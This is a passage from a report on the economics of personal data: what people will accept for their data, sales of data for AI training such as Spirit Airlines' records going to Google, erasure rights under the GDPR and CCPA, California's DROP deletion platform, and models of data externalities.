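Companies can also offer a better or cheaper service in exchange for data. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. They asked whether participants would give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for more personal answers, or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), the average answer was below 50 for every kind of access.

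The survey cannot show that people value their email at more than $200 a month. We can't tell from an average below 50 how many people refused, and the $200 subscription may be worth far less than its price to the person being offered it. Someone who would pay only $15 a month for the premium service, and would want $20 a month to open her email to it, should refuse even though $20 is a tenth of the advertised price.

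The same people already tell chatbots a great deal. In the survey, 82 percent rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed health and 35 percent their finances. Someone who describes a symptom to a chatbot gets advice about it, whereas access to her whole inbox reveals many things unrelated to her question.

Participants also rated 30 short descriptions of an organisation receiving their conversations. They found the transfer more acceptable if they had consented to it, or if names and other identifying details had been removed. Ratings did not differ detectably between hospitals and technology companies as recipients, or between research and advertising as purposes. The X experiments also found that the type of buyer had only a small effect, but in those experiments removing sensitive data did not significantly affect choices. People may think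 a safeguard is right without it changing their decision, particularly when they can refuse.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, a 2026 experiment by Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, put small amounts of real money at stake. In a simulated shop, 610 participants could choose an AI assistant that used their personal data to pick better products, which earned them more. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal in a later round. Some participants shared their age, gender and income range, and others shared answers about their attitudes to risk, time and fairness. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

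When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half chose the assistant, the same as in the comparison group. So they did not appear to mind the leak beyond the money it would cost them. Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, a range with the same 30 percent midpoint. Significantly fewer of them used the assistant when the risk was a leak than when it was a surcharge.

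Real AI services are closer to the second case, because hardly anyone knows the odds of a leak. The result supports Cofone's view that uncertainty about harm affects what people do with their data. However, he uses uncertainty to explain why people give data away, while here it made them more cautious. Erlei and colleagues note that earlier findings on the direction of the effect are also mixed.

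Participants could then use the BDM method to bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak in a second round. If a leak costs 20 coins and has a 30 percent chance, the guarantee saves six coins on average, so a person who cares only about her average earnings would pay up to six. Participants bid more than such calculations implied. The shoppers and newspaper readers, by contrast, would hardly pay for privacy. But unlike with most real labels, the guarantee always held and participants knew how much money a leak would cost them.

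People may overbid out of caution rather than because they value privacy for its own sake, since cautious people pay more than the average loss for any kind of insurance. They may also bid high because they misunderstand the BDM bidding procedure.

### What buyers offer people

Companies that want personal data to train AI have begun to put prices on it. In May 2025, Axios reported in *Gen Z's new side hustle* that the polling company Generation Lab was offering $50 or more a month to people who installed a tracker called Verb on their phones. Verb recorded what they browsed, bought and streamed, but did not track their bank accounts.

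In August 2026, Verb opened a marketplace where any company can buy such data. Sellers can exclude types of data, block particular buyers and set their own price, and Verb suggests an estimate (Axios, *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, 2026). Verb leaves out passwords, text messages and health data. Its chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI labs to be the largest buyers. Seeing a list of prices greatly changed what Facebook users asked for, so Verb's estimate may influence the going rate as much as sellers' own views do.

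Other companies pay much less. Vana, a startup that lets people pool their data and sell access to it, had more than a million contributors in 2025, who had typically received a few dollars each, according to Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025). Quartz (2026) repeats an explanation from Vana's creator, Anna Kazlauskas: "My data on its own isn't that valuable". Data pooled from millions of people is valuable. A contributor's payout therefore depends on what her records add to the pool, which may have little to do with what she loses by sharing them.

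An app called Neon recorded users' phone calls and sold the recordings for AI training. It paid 15 to 30 cents a minute, up to $30 a day, according to heise online's *For AI training*. At the lowest rate, a user would have to talk for more than three hours to reach the daily limit. Neon was for a time the fourth most installed iPhone app in the United States. Chinese companies have promised large sums to people who license their faces for AI-made dramas and adverts, but Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that few had earned much.

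Meta adopted another method in August 2026, when it released a coding agent that costs much less for users who let the company train its models on their work. Users may see the price difference as a charge for privacy or as a payment for their data, and the gift-card experiment suggests that how they see it could change many people's choices.

### Buying people's work from their employers

The larger sums go to companies that sell records of their employees' work. Data brokers have offered companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal documents, emails and Slack messages, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of WIRED's investigation. These are opening offers, so the final prices may be lower.

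Smaller companies sell their files when they close. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) gives the example of Keelan Miskell, who received about $25,000 for the code of his failed crypto startup and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data. SimpleClosure, which brokered the sale, has handled more than 150 such deals. AI developers use the records to build practice environments where AI agents learn office tasks. No company has published a test comparing this kind of data with the alternatives, so even the buyers' estimates of its value are uncertain.

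The largest known sale was of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey) reported in August that Google had won the bankruptcy auction. The data included about 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 176,000 employee records. The $10 million price works out to about $57 per employee record if it is assigned entirely to those records, or under two cents per message if it is assigned entirely to the emails and Teams messages.

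The flight attendants' union sued, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that the union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google also promised to remove identifying details, let an independent assessor check the result and not try to identify anyone. A judge approved the sale in November. In *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), EPIC lawyer Mayu Tobin-Miyaji doubts that removing names is enough.

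### Offers and valuations side by side

The table puts these offers next to some of the valuations from experiments and surveys.

| Data | Amount | Paid for | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Facebook profile, with messages | $750 | One sale to one buyer | Median price asked |
| X archive, sensitive data removed | $0.25 to $2 | Each of several buyers | Asked by most of those willing to sell |
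| Five years of Amazon purchases | Nothing to $0.50 | One handover, possibly followed by publication | Accepted by about four in five |
| Browsing history, shared by a phone carrier | $4.25 | Each month | Estimate from an American survey |
| Phone activity, through Verb in 2025 | $50 or more | Each month | Offer |
| Pooled data, through Vana | A few dollars | Everything contributed so far | Typical payout |
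| Recorded calls, through Neon | $0.15 to $0.30 | Each minute | Offer |
| Spirit Airlines staff data | About $57 | Each employee record | Sale price, paid to the company |

Verb's $50 a month is about twelve times the survey estimate for browsing history, so on that comparison many people should accept. The payments would take 15 months to add up to the median price of a Facebook profile, but a profile is a fixed archive, while the tracker collects new data every day. Verb also pays for the inconvenience of keeping a tracker on one's phone, whereas the survey respondents only had to imagine their carrier sharing records it already had.

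Vana's payout of a few dollars is a tiny fraction of $750, yet more than a million people contributed. This is possible because a buyer can find a million people among those with the lowest prices and never deal with the median seller. In the Facebook experiments, the people with the lowest prices were more often poor. The Vana payout also doesn't show whether a contributor would sell to several other buyers, whereas the X prices assume at least 25.

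The evidence that people will sell their data cheaply comes from studies in which the buyers were quite unlike Google or an AI lab. The people who sold their Amazon histories sold them to university researchers, and the companies in the X experiments were explicitly not big technology firms. The survey of ChatGPT users covered big technology firms, but it measured what respondents found acceptable and set no price.

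Nobody has measured what price employees would ask for their work data. The Spirit staff bargained only over which records Google could have and how it must treat them, not over money. The price stayed at $10 million after Google gave up the medical and disciplinary records, which suggests that the records employees most wanted to protect were worth little to the buyer.

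## Deleting data: legal rights, a paid service and mass requests

Spirit's staff could bargain only over which records Google received, because the airline had the right to sell the files. Someone with a legal right to erasure is in a stronger position, because a company that wants to keep her data must either hope she doesn't ask for its deletion or give her a reason not to ask. European and Californian law both give people this right and let them use it for free, but they differ on whether a company may pay people to leave their data in place.

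### Erasure in Europe

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to erasure on six grounds. Whether the mapping company must erase Ruth's log depends on its legal ground for holding it. If she consented and then withdraws her consent, the company must erase the log unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. If the company relied on its own legitimate interests, such as improving its traffic forecasts, she can object, but it may keep the log if its reasons override hers. If she objects to its using the log to send her adverts, it cannot rely on overriding reasons. In every case, it may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

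A company that has published the log must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and the available technology, to tell others who are processing it that Ruth wants their copies erased.

Requests are normally free under Article 12(5) of the GDPR. According to *What will it cost?*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a company may charge a fee or refuse only if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because someone keeps asking for the same thing. Even then, the fee must reflect administrative costs, so the company cannot charge for the value of the data it loses. Making people pay to withdraw their data, as one proposal for machine unlearning does, would therefore conflict with the GDPR whenever they had a valid claim to erasure.

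Pay-or-accept walls on newspaper sites charge for reading without being tracked, not for deletion. A reader who accepts tracking can later withdraw her consent and ask for erasure without paying, although she will probably see the wall again on her next visit.

The GDPR has no specific rule on paying people to leave their data in place, but its consent rules limit such deals. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time and without detriment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2019 guidelines that people can agree to the processing of their data but cannot trade away their fundamental rights. So the mapping company could pay Ruth $50 a year not to delete her log, but it could not hold her to the agreement. If it demanded the money back when she changed her mind, a regulator would probably regard that as a detriment. Stopping future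 payments would be easier to defend.

A company in Europe therefore cannot permanently buy Ruth's right to delete her data. It can only pay her not to use that right for a time, and she should charge less for this than for a permanent sale, because she can still have the data deleted if the risk grows.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced in October that national governments had agreed how they want to amend them (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments now have to negotiate the changes with the European Parliament. One of their aims is to streamline AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. If that allows more companies to train models without consent, fewer people will be able to get their data erased simply by withdrawing consent.

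### Paying for retention in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also makes deletion free, with a similar exception for unfounded or excessive requests. The right has been narrower than the European one because it covers only data that a business collected directly from the person. A law signed in September will extend it to data bought or obtained from others, starting on 1 January 2027, according to *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

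Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA expressly allows a business to pay people for the collection, sale or retention of their personal information. The business must first explain the terms and get the person's consent, and she can leave the programme at any time. If she declines, it must wait a year before asking again. The terms may not be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. Another section voids any contract that waives a person's rights under the act, so a Californian cannot permanently sell her right to delete either.

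State regulations also require the business to give people a good-faith estimate of what their data is worth, describe how it calculated that estimate, and explain how the payment or price difference is reasonably related to it. In one example from the regulations, a music service has a free version and one that costs $5 a month, and only paying customers can opt out of the sale of their data. This is unlawful discrimination unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data to the business.

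The business can choose from several methods of calculation, including the data's marginal value, its average value, and the revenue or profit it brings in. These can give very different results. Suppose the mapping company earns $12 million a year from the movements of a million users and spends $9 million on collecting and processing them. Ruth's data is worth $12 a year by revenue and $3 by profit. Its marginal value may be only a few cents, because the maps would be almost as good without her.

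None of these methods is based on what the data is worth to Ruth, so a payment can satisfy the regulations and still be too small for her to accept. If Facebook paid for profiles based on the $400 it expected to earn from each user over three years, the payment would have been too low for the 60 percent of participants in the survey by Collis and colleagues who first asked for more than that. However, those participants were pricing a one-off copy.

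The rule does more to restrain companies that charge people for refusing. The German publisher in the study of pay-or-accept walls earned about €0.24 a month from a tracked reader. A Californian publisher that earned the same could count all of it as the value of the reader's data and still struggle to justify charging her several dollars a month not to be tracked, unless most of the charge paid for something else, such as removing the adverts.

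### A deletion service with a price

Most Americans have no broad right to make data brokers delete their records, so some pay a company to send the requests. Wu and colleagues chose this service for their study because it is a form of privacy people can actually buy. They planned to recruit 4,000 Americans through YouGov and offer them a year's subscription to HelloPrivacy, which monitors 90 large brokers and gets them to delete a subscriber's data.

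Participants enter the lottery for the $50 bonus before learning what the survey is about. Later, they say whether they would spend any of the bonus on the service. Only those who say yes go on to the price list, which rises from $5 to $50 in steps of $5. Someone who would pay $3 says yes to the first question and no to every price, so the researchers can distinguish them from someone who would pay nothing.

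Participants gain only slightly from answering honestly under this procedure. Suppose a participant would pay up to $20 but carelessly accepts $25 and $30 as well. If the draw picks one of those prices, she overpays by $5 or $10, an average of $1.50 across the ten prices. She has only a 1-in-50 chance of winning the bonus, so the mistake costs her three cents on average. The bonus is also a windfall, and people may spend a possible prize more freely than their wages.

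The researchers planned to randomly assign people to three groups of about 1,300. One group would see an infographic on how brokers get data from government sources, another would see one on how they get it from businesses, and the control group would see neither. Both infographics also explain what brokers sell, such as marketing lists and people-search pages, and how these products affect people. If the two informed groups offered different amounts, the cause would have to be the source of the data, because the rest of the information is the same. If both offered more than the control group, the researchers could not tell whether the information about sources or about consequences caused the increase.

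Before naming a price, participants guess how many of the 90 brokers have their data. Wu and colleagues model willingness to pay (WTP) as depending on this guess and on how much the person minds being exposed, but they do not predict whether a higher guess will raise or lower WTP. Someone who thinks 80 brokers have her file may worry more than someone who thinks five do, or she may think it is too late to do anything.

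Two of the later questions could show why someone refuses to pay. Participants rate how strongly they agree that it is unfair to have to pay for deletion, and that brokers would collect the data again. A person who refuses to pay and strongly agrees with the first statement may be protesting. If she agrees with the second, she may want the data deleted but doubt that the service would work. Neither the mall experiment nor the DVD experiment could distinguish these reasons from indifference.

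No final results are public. Wu and colleagues last updated the study's registration in July 2024. The registration then listed the experiment as in development and linked to no paper. That November, Harper (2024), in *How Much Do Consumers Hate Online Ads?*, mentioned a recent presentation of the work but could not find the paper online.

The only results come from the 2022 pilot, in which Wu and colleagues offered a deletion service to 300 people recruited at Cornell University. Some participants learned which of their data was exposed and could then change what they had offered to pay. About 25 percent of them did so, compared with 15 to 16 percent of the control group. If each group had about 100 people, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

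The participants who learned about their own exposure tended to lower their offers, perhaps because they had feared something worse or decided that deletion was hopeless. In the Facebook experiment, almost everyone who revised a price after reading about revenue or a lawsuit raised it. Participants in the two studies received different information, but if information often makes sellers ask for more and buyers offer less, educating people about their data will widen the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP).

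### When 23andMe went bankrupt

In March 2025 the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and put its business up for sale, including the genetic data of about 15 million customers. California's attorney general had just reminded customers that they could delete their data, and officials in other states soon did the same. Customers could request deletion for free through their account settings.

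In June, Joe Selsavage, the interim chief executive, told a committee of the House of Representatives that about 1.9 million customers, or around 15 percent, had asked the company to delete their data. That is 12.7 percent of 15 million customers, so the company was probably using a base of about 13 million. Either way, one customer in seven or eight asked within three months.

After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, its customers faced the prospect that someone they had not chosen would own their genetic data, and they saw a flood of news about it. In Wu's experiment with personality scores, the prospect of resale alone roughly doubled the share of people who refused every price. The 23andMe customers had already handed over their data, so they could refuse only by deleting it.

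Deletion was free, but customers lost the ancestry and health reports they had paid for, and their lists of relatives, unless they saved copies first. Hackers had taken information about 6.9 million customers in 2023, so some people may have thought it was too late for deletion to help. Deletion could not remove data from research that had already finished, and the laboratories could keep some genetic information to meet legal requirements.

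So the other 85 percent or more were not necessarily content to see their data sold. Some had probably forgotten about the account or missed the news. Others liked the service, or were glad to contribute to research, which about four in five customers had agreed to. The 1.9 million requests show that at least that many people cared enough to give up the service, but not how much money they would have accepted to leave their data in place.

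TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million, or about $20 per customer. Offering every customer more than that would have cost more than buying the company.

### California's deletion platform

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, Californians who wanted data brokers to stop selling their information had to tell each broker separately, and more than 500 brokers had registered with the state, according to the California State Senate's *How Californians can use a new state website to block hundreds of data brokers*. At five minutes each, 500 requests would take about 42 hours. In January 2026 CalPrivacy opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets people send one free request to all registered brokers. The Delete Act, which created the platform, covers any personal information a broker has about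 a person, including data it bought, with exceptions such as public records.

The counts below come from CalPrivacy, its officials and the senator who wrote the law. The only available denominator is about 35 million Californian internet users, a number a member of the agency's board gave in February, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*. Each total is a rounded minimum, so the daily averages are rough.

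| Date in 2026 | People signed up | Share of 35 million internet users | New sign-ups per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 155,000 | 0.4% | 7,800 |
| 27 February | 242,000 | 0.7% | 2,300 |
| 2 June | 300,000 | 0.9% | 600 |
| Early October | 550,000 | 1.6% | 2,100 |
| 24 November | 600,000 | 1.7% | 900 |

The January figure comes from InMenlo's *DROP privacy law is proving popular with Californians* (2026), and the November figure comes from Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026).

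The number of sign-ups doesn't show how much Californians value their privacy. In CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), Tom Kemp, the agency's director, said that the first 300,000 sign-ups to the platform showed "how strongly Californians value their privacy". Sign-ups did beat the agency's own forecasts, but more than 98 percent of the state's internet users had still not signed up by late November. By the same reasoning, those users would hardly value their privacy.

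CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by early October, 99 percent of the platform's users had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. The average user has now obtained more than 200 deletions, according to Smalley, which is more than twice the number of brokers in the study by Wu and colleagues. A Californian asked to pay for HelloPrivacy today would already have a free substitute that reaches over 650 brokers.

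However, the brokers themselves report these deletions. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, on the blog of the privacy company Sirveil, points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt information, data it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. Deleting one email address counts the same as deleting a full profile. Independent audits start in 2028.

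The platform leaves brokers little room to pay people to keep their data in. A broker receives scrambled identifiers, matches them against its own records, and must delete what it finds, along with anything it acquires later. It has no chance to make an offer during this process. The Delete Act does let people leave particular brokers out of a request, so a broker could pay someone in advance to exclude it. But most people have never heard of the broker, so it would first have to tell them who it is and what it has been selling.

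### Why so few people ask

Three things besides a person's valuation decide whether she uses a free service like this one. She must have heard of it, she must find it worth the trouble, and she must believe that it will work. If v is what complete deletion would be worth to her, p is the chance she thinks the request will achieve it, and c is the cost of asking in time and inconvenience, then she asks only if she knows about the platform and

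p × v > c

PPC Land reports that a request takes eight minutes on average. For someone who values her time at $20 an hour, those eight minutes are worth about $2.70. The table shows five invented people, four of whom would value complete deletion equally.

| Person | Value of deletion | Chance she thinks it works | Expected gain | Cost of asking | Knows about it | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
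| Informed and hopeful | $20 | 50% | $10 | $2.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Has not heard of it | $20 | 50% | $10 | $2.70 | No | No |
| Thinks brokers will ignore it | $20 | 10% | $2 | $2.70 | Yes | No |
| Dislikes giving the state her details | $20 | 50% | $10 | $12 | Yes | No |
| Hardly minds | $2 | 50% | $1 | $2.70 | Yes | No |

Only one person in five asks for deletion, although four in five would pay up to $20 for it if they could be sure it would happen. A researcher who saw only the requests could not tell whether the people who didn't ask cared about deletion.

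The same problem affects the real figure of 1.7 percent. If every internet user in California knew about DROP, only 1.7 percent thought it worth eight minutes, but if one in twenty knew, about a third of them thought so. Nobody has published a survey of how many Californians have heard of the platform, so either is possible.

The cookie banners point towards the second reading. When a site lets visitors refuse tracking with one click, between a fifth and nearly half decline at least some of it. Every visitor sees the banner and can answer it in a second, while a Californian must find out about DROP, prove where she lives and fill in a form. Being tracked on one site is different from having a file with a broker, but it is hard to believe that ten times as many people mind being tracked as mind having a file.

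Sign-ups also depended on more than price, because their rate changed while the platform stayed free. The rate was highest at launch, fell to 600 a day in the spring, and then more than tripled over the summer. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, which made the platform more credible and probably brought it more news coverage. The counts don't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

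Advertising may have attracted fewer users than the launch. CalPrivacy had $2.5 million to spend by June on a campaign that it planned to extend to radio, television and print in March. If it spent the full amount and the campaign brought in all 58,000 people who joined between 27 February and 2 June, the cost was about $43 per person. That is close to $50, the highest price that Wu and colleagues asked people to consider paying for a deletion service. Some of the 58,000 would have joined anyway, so the cost per additional user was probably higher.

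Even people who have decided to request deletion seem to be put off by extra effort. According to PPC Land, 94 percent of requests in the first eight weeks included a phone number and 91 percent an email address, which people know by heart. Only 10 percent included a mobile advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers and has to be looked up in the phone's settings. CalPrivacy says that including such identifiers makes brokers more likely to find and delete the data. Some phones disable the code automatically, but many users probably left it out because they had to look it up.

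A person who signs up must trust brokers to obey, and must trust the state with the phone number and email address she wants deleted elsewhere. CalPrivacy's answers to ten common questions include one on why the platform needs personal information that brokers may already have. The agency says that brokers need it to find her records, and that the platform scrambles what she enters so that nobody in the state government can read it. People who don't find that convincing may care about privacy more than those who sign up.

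These obstacles also help explain why 23andMe's customers asked for deletion about seven times as often as Californians used DROP, even though deleting a DNA account meant losing a service. The customers knew the company had their data because they had mailed it their saliva, they already had accounts, and the bankruptcy was national news. Most people have never dealt with a data broker or seen the file it holds on them. Genetic data may also matter more to people than a marketing profile, but we cannot tell how much more from these two rates.

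CalPrivacy could measure how much effort, distrust and lack of awareness each hold people back by sending different letters to randomly chosen Californians and comparing sign-ups. One group would get a letter describing the platform, another the same letter with a form already filled in, and a third a letter reporting how many brokers had deleted data for people in their county. To put a dollar figure on deletion, the agency would also need to vary a payment, for example by offering randomly chosen people different sums for finishing the form. The smallest sum that persuaded an informed person would roughly equal the amount by which the trouble of asking exceeded the benefit she expected.

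## Why a market price can understate the loss

A payment experiment like that would measure what deletion is worth to a person while the brokers keep everyone else's files. That can be much less than she loses from companies knowing about her, because a company can still infer a good deal about her from data on people who resemble her. Economists call this a data externality. One person's decision to share data changes what a company can work out about others, who had no say in the decision and get no payment.

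*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people with correlated traits. Each person's data is a noisy signal of something the platform wants to predict about her. More accurate predictions benefit the platform and harm the people they are about, both in proportion to the fall in the predictions' average squared error. The platform offers each person a price for her data, which she accepts or refuses.

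### Two people with similar data

Suppose the mapping company wants to predict how often Ruth and her husband Tom eat out. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each of them has a variance of 1. Their habits have a correlation of 0.9 because they usually go out together. Each phone log shows its owner's habit with a random error that also has a variance of 1. Ruth would lose $10 if the company knew her habit exactly, and proportionally less if its knowledge were less exact.

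If other people's data has already removed a share L of the company's uncertainty about Ruth, her own log removes a further

(1 − L)² / (2 − L)

If Tom has not sold his log, L is zero and Ruth's log removes 0.5 of the company's uncertainty about her. She would accept $5, which equals her loss. If Tom has sold, his log has already removed 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 of that uncertainty. Hers then removes only another 0.595² ÷ 1.595 = 0.222, so she would accept $2.22. But the two logs together remove 0.627, which costs her $6.27.

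The missing $4.05 is the harm Tom's sale does to Ruth whether or not she sells. Tom is in the same position, so the company can buy both logs for $4.44, less than the $5 it would pay for just one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people's data costs less than one person's whenever the correlation is above about 0.85.

Ruth is not making a mistake when she accepts $2.22. A perfectly designed price list would produce the same figure, because it is the least she would accept once Tom has sold. It correctly measures what she loses by her own decision to sell, but not what she loses because the company can buy data from both of them.

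The gap widens in larger groups. The table gives the same model's results for groups in which every pair of people has a correlation of 0.9.

| People who sell | Price each accepts | Loss to each | Company pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $2.22 | $6.27 | $4.44 |
| 10 | $0.36 | $8.28 | $3.57 |
| 100 | $0.11 | $9.00 | $11.09 |

### Withdrawing alone and together

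Suppose Ruth and Tom have both sold their logs, and the law lets them demand erasure. If only Ruth withdraws, she recovers just $2.22 of her $6.27 loss, because the company still has Tom's log. Tom recovers $1.27, because Ruth's log had helped the company predict him too. If Tom then withdraws, he recovers his remaining $5 and Ruth her remaining $4.05. Erasing both logs is worth $12.54 to the couple, but neither would pay more than $2.22 to withdraw alone. In the group of 100, a person who withdraws alone recovers 11 cents of her $9 loss.

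This gives people another reason not to pay for a deletion service, or not to spend eight minutes on a free one. It applies less to facts that other people's records don't reveal, such as a phone number, and brokers hold many such facts.

The same thing happens when a company has trained a model on the data. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), an analysis of data protection law, notes that removing one person from a training set would often barely change the patterns the model has learned, and that the right to erasure is more useful when people exercise it collectively. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) show in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that coordinated deletion requests can, in theory, affect a model differently from uncoordinated ones, and they find such differences in experiments with image models.

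### When too much data changes hands

Whether the couple's sales are wasteful depends on how much the company gains. Suppose the company gains $4 from knowing Ruth's or Tom's habit exactly, and that person loses $10. Neither log should then be sold. If their habits were unrelated, neither log would be sold, because each would be worth $2 to the company and its owner would want $5 for it.

With a correlation of 0.9, the two logs together are worth $5.02 to the company and cost it $4.44, so it buys both and makes 58 cents. The couple receive $4.44 for a loss of $12.54, so the couple and the company are $7.52 worse off in total.

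Ruth and Tom will each accept $2.22 only if they expect the other to sell. If Ruth thought Tom would refuse, she would want $5. At any price between $2.22 and $5, the couple might both sell or both refuse, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. Without that assumption, the platform might have to pay one of them $5 before the other would accept $2.22, for a total of $7.22, which is more than the data is worth to it. In practice, many people do expect their data to be exposed whatever they do, judging by the EU survey in which most respondents saw no alternative to handing it over.

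Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people who value their privacy less than the platform values their information always sell their data. This does no damage if the data of people who value their privacy more is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If the data of one of them is correlated with a seller's, the market reveals too much information whenever she values her privacy highly enough. She may keep her data and be exposed anyway, or give up and sell it cheaply.

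They also show that a data market can do more harm than good overall. In one of their examples, ten people value their privacy at 0.9 times what the information is worth to the platform, and ten others value it at more than that worth. If the second group values privacy at five times the platform's gain, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.08 between members of the two groups is enough to make closing the market an improvement. That correlation is weak, but the example makes the result easy to reach. The willing sellers value their privacy at nearly as much as the platform gains, so the benefits of trade are small.

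Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Some users may switch platforms to avoid predictions about them based on other people's data, and everyone then loses some of the benefit of being on the same network.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that collects everyone's data and removes from the sellers' data whatever would help predict people who refuse to sell. Ruth could then refuse and reveal nothing, so the company would have to pay her the full $6.27 to get both logs. A company that gained only $4 from exact knowledge would buy neither log. However, everyone, including people who refuse to sell, must trust the mediator to hold their data.

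The results hold even if the platform does not know how much each person values privacy and nobody knows the exact correlations. They do assume that each additional person's data adds less than the data before it, and that people care only about how accurately the platform can predict them. The second assumption is more doubtful, given the taste for privacy that Lin measured. If Ruth simply dislikes a company reading her log, Tom's sale does not lower her price.

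In VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people may be willing to pay little for privacy even when its true value is higher, because other people may already have revealed information about them. This could help explain low prices for shopping or location data, but not the lowest prices in the experiments. At Carnegie Mellon, everyone offered 25 cents for their quiz score or weight accepted, although other people's choices did not reveal this information.

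### When other people's data helps

People can also benefit from other people's data. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The consumers are unsure how much they want the product, and they see the pooled data too. The data helps them choose better, but it also helps the producer charge each of them closer to the most she would pay.

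The effect depends on why people's data is related. The table shows two cases for a very large market, calculated from the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues. In one, everyone has the same taste, and each person's own information explains 90 percent of the variation in it. In the other, people have unrelated needs but share a mistaken impression, as they might about the risk of an illness. Each person's own information explains only 20 percent of the variation in their needs, but comparing everyone's data removes the shared mistake. Amounts are per consumer, in units where willingness to pay has a variance of 1.

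| | Same taste, already well known | Different needs, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of sharing on the consumer, before payment | −0.325 | +0.025 |
| What the producer would pay for the data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least the consumer would accept | about 0 | 0.375 |
| Intermediary's profit | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Effect on everyone together | −0.075 | +0.275 |

When all consumers have the same taste, the price of their data is far lower than the loss from selling it. The producer can learn what one consumer wants from the others' data, so each consumer gets almost nothing, even though the sale leaves consumers worse off.

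When people make the same mistake, the price is too high. A consumer gains slightly if everyone shares their data, but she would gain more by withholding hers, since she would still learn from the others' data and the producer could not set a price for her. So she wants 0.375 to take part, but the producer would pay only 0.25, and the market fails even though sharing would benefit everyone.

Location and shopping data seem closer to the case of a known taste, since people already know where they go and what they like. Medical data may be closer to the case of a shared mistake, and Bergemann and colleagues use health as their example.

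They also find that the intermediary earns more if it removes consumers' identities. The producer must then charge everyone the same price, which hurts consumers less, so they ask for less money for their data. As the market grows, the payment to each person falls towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed sum, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of people. This fits the few dollars that contributors to Vana's data pool typically receive. But the payment to each person does not fall to zero if the data identifies people and their tastes differ.

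Other models give different answers on whether markets lead to too much data sharing. Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, finds that a firm choosing what to buy never collects less information than is efficient. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, studies a firm that passes on data it already holds, and finds that some gain and others lose.

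In Sun's example, a retailer shares a customer's data with an insurer, which charges $3 if it thinks more than a third of similar customers would pay that much, and $1 otherwise. One customer's data can move the insurer's estimate for similar customers above or below a third, so some people may pay $3 instead of $1, and others $1 instead of $3. Sun concludes that it would be better to let each customer refuse to have other people's records used to set her price than to ban disclosure or leave it unregulated.

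### When asking for a price reveals the data

Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, point out that the price a person asks for their data can itself be private, so a buyer can harm people just by learning their prices. If Alice visits a cancer specialist and then asks for much more money for her medical records, anyone who sees her new price can guess why.

They consider an analyst who wants to know how many of a hospital's patients have an embarrassing condition. The hospital has the records, so patients cannot lie about the condition, but they can lie about the payment they would accept. The analyst protects them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the result. An analysis is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 1 + ε when ε is small. A patient with valuation v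 loses v × ε when the analyst uses her data. If v is $1,000 and ε is 0.005, she must receive at least $5 to cover the loss.

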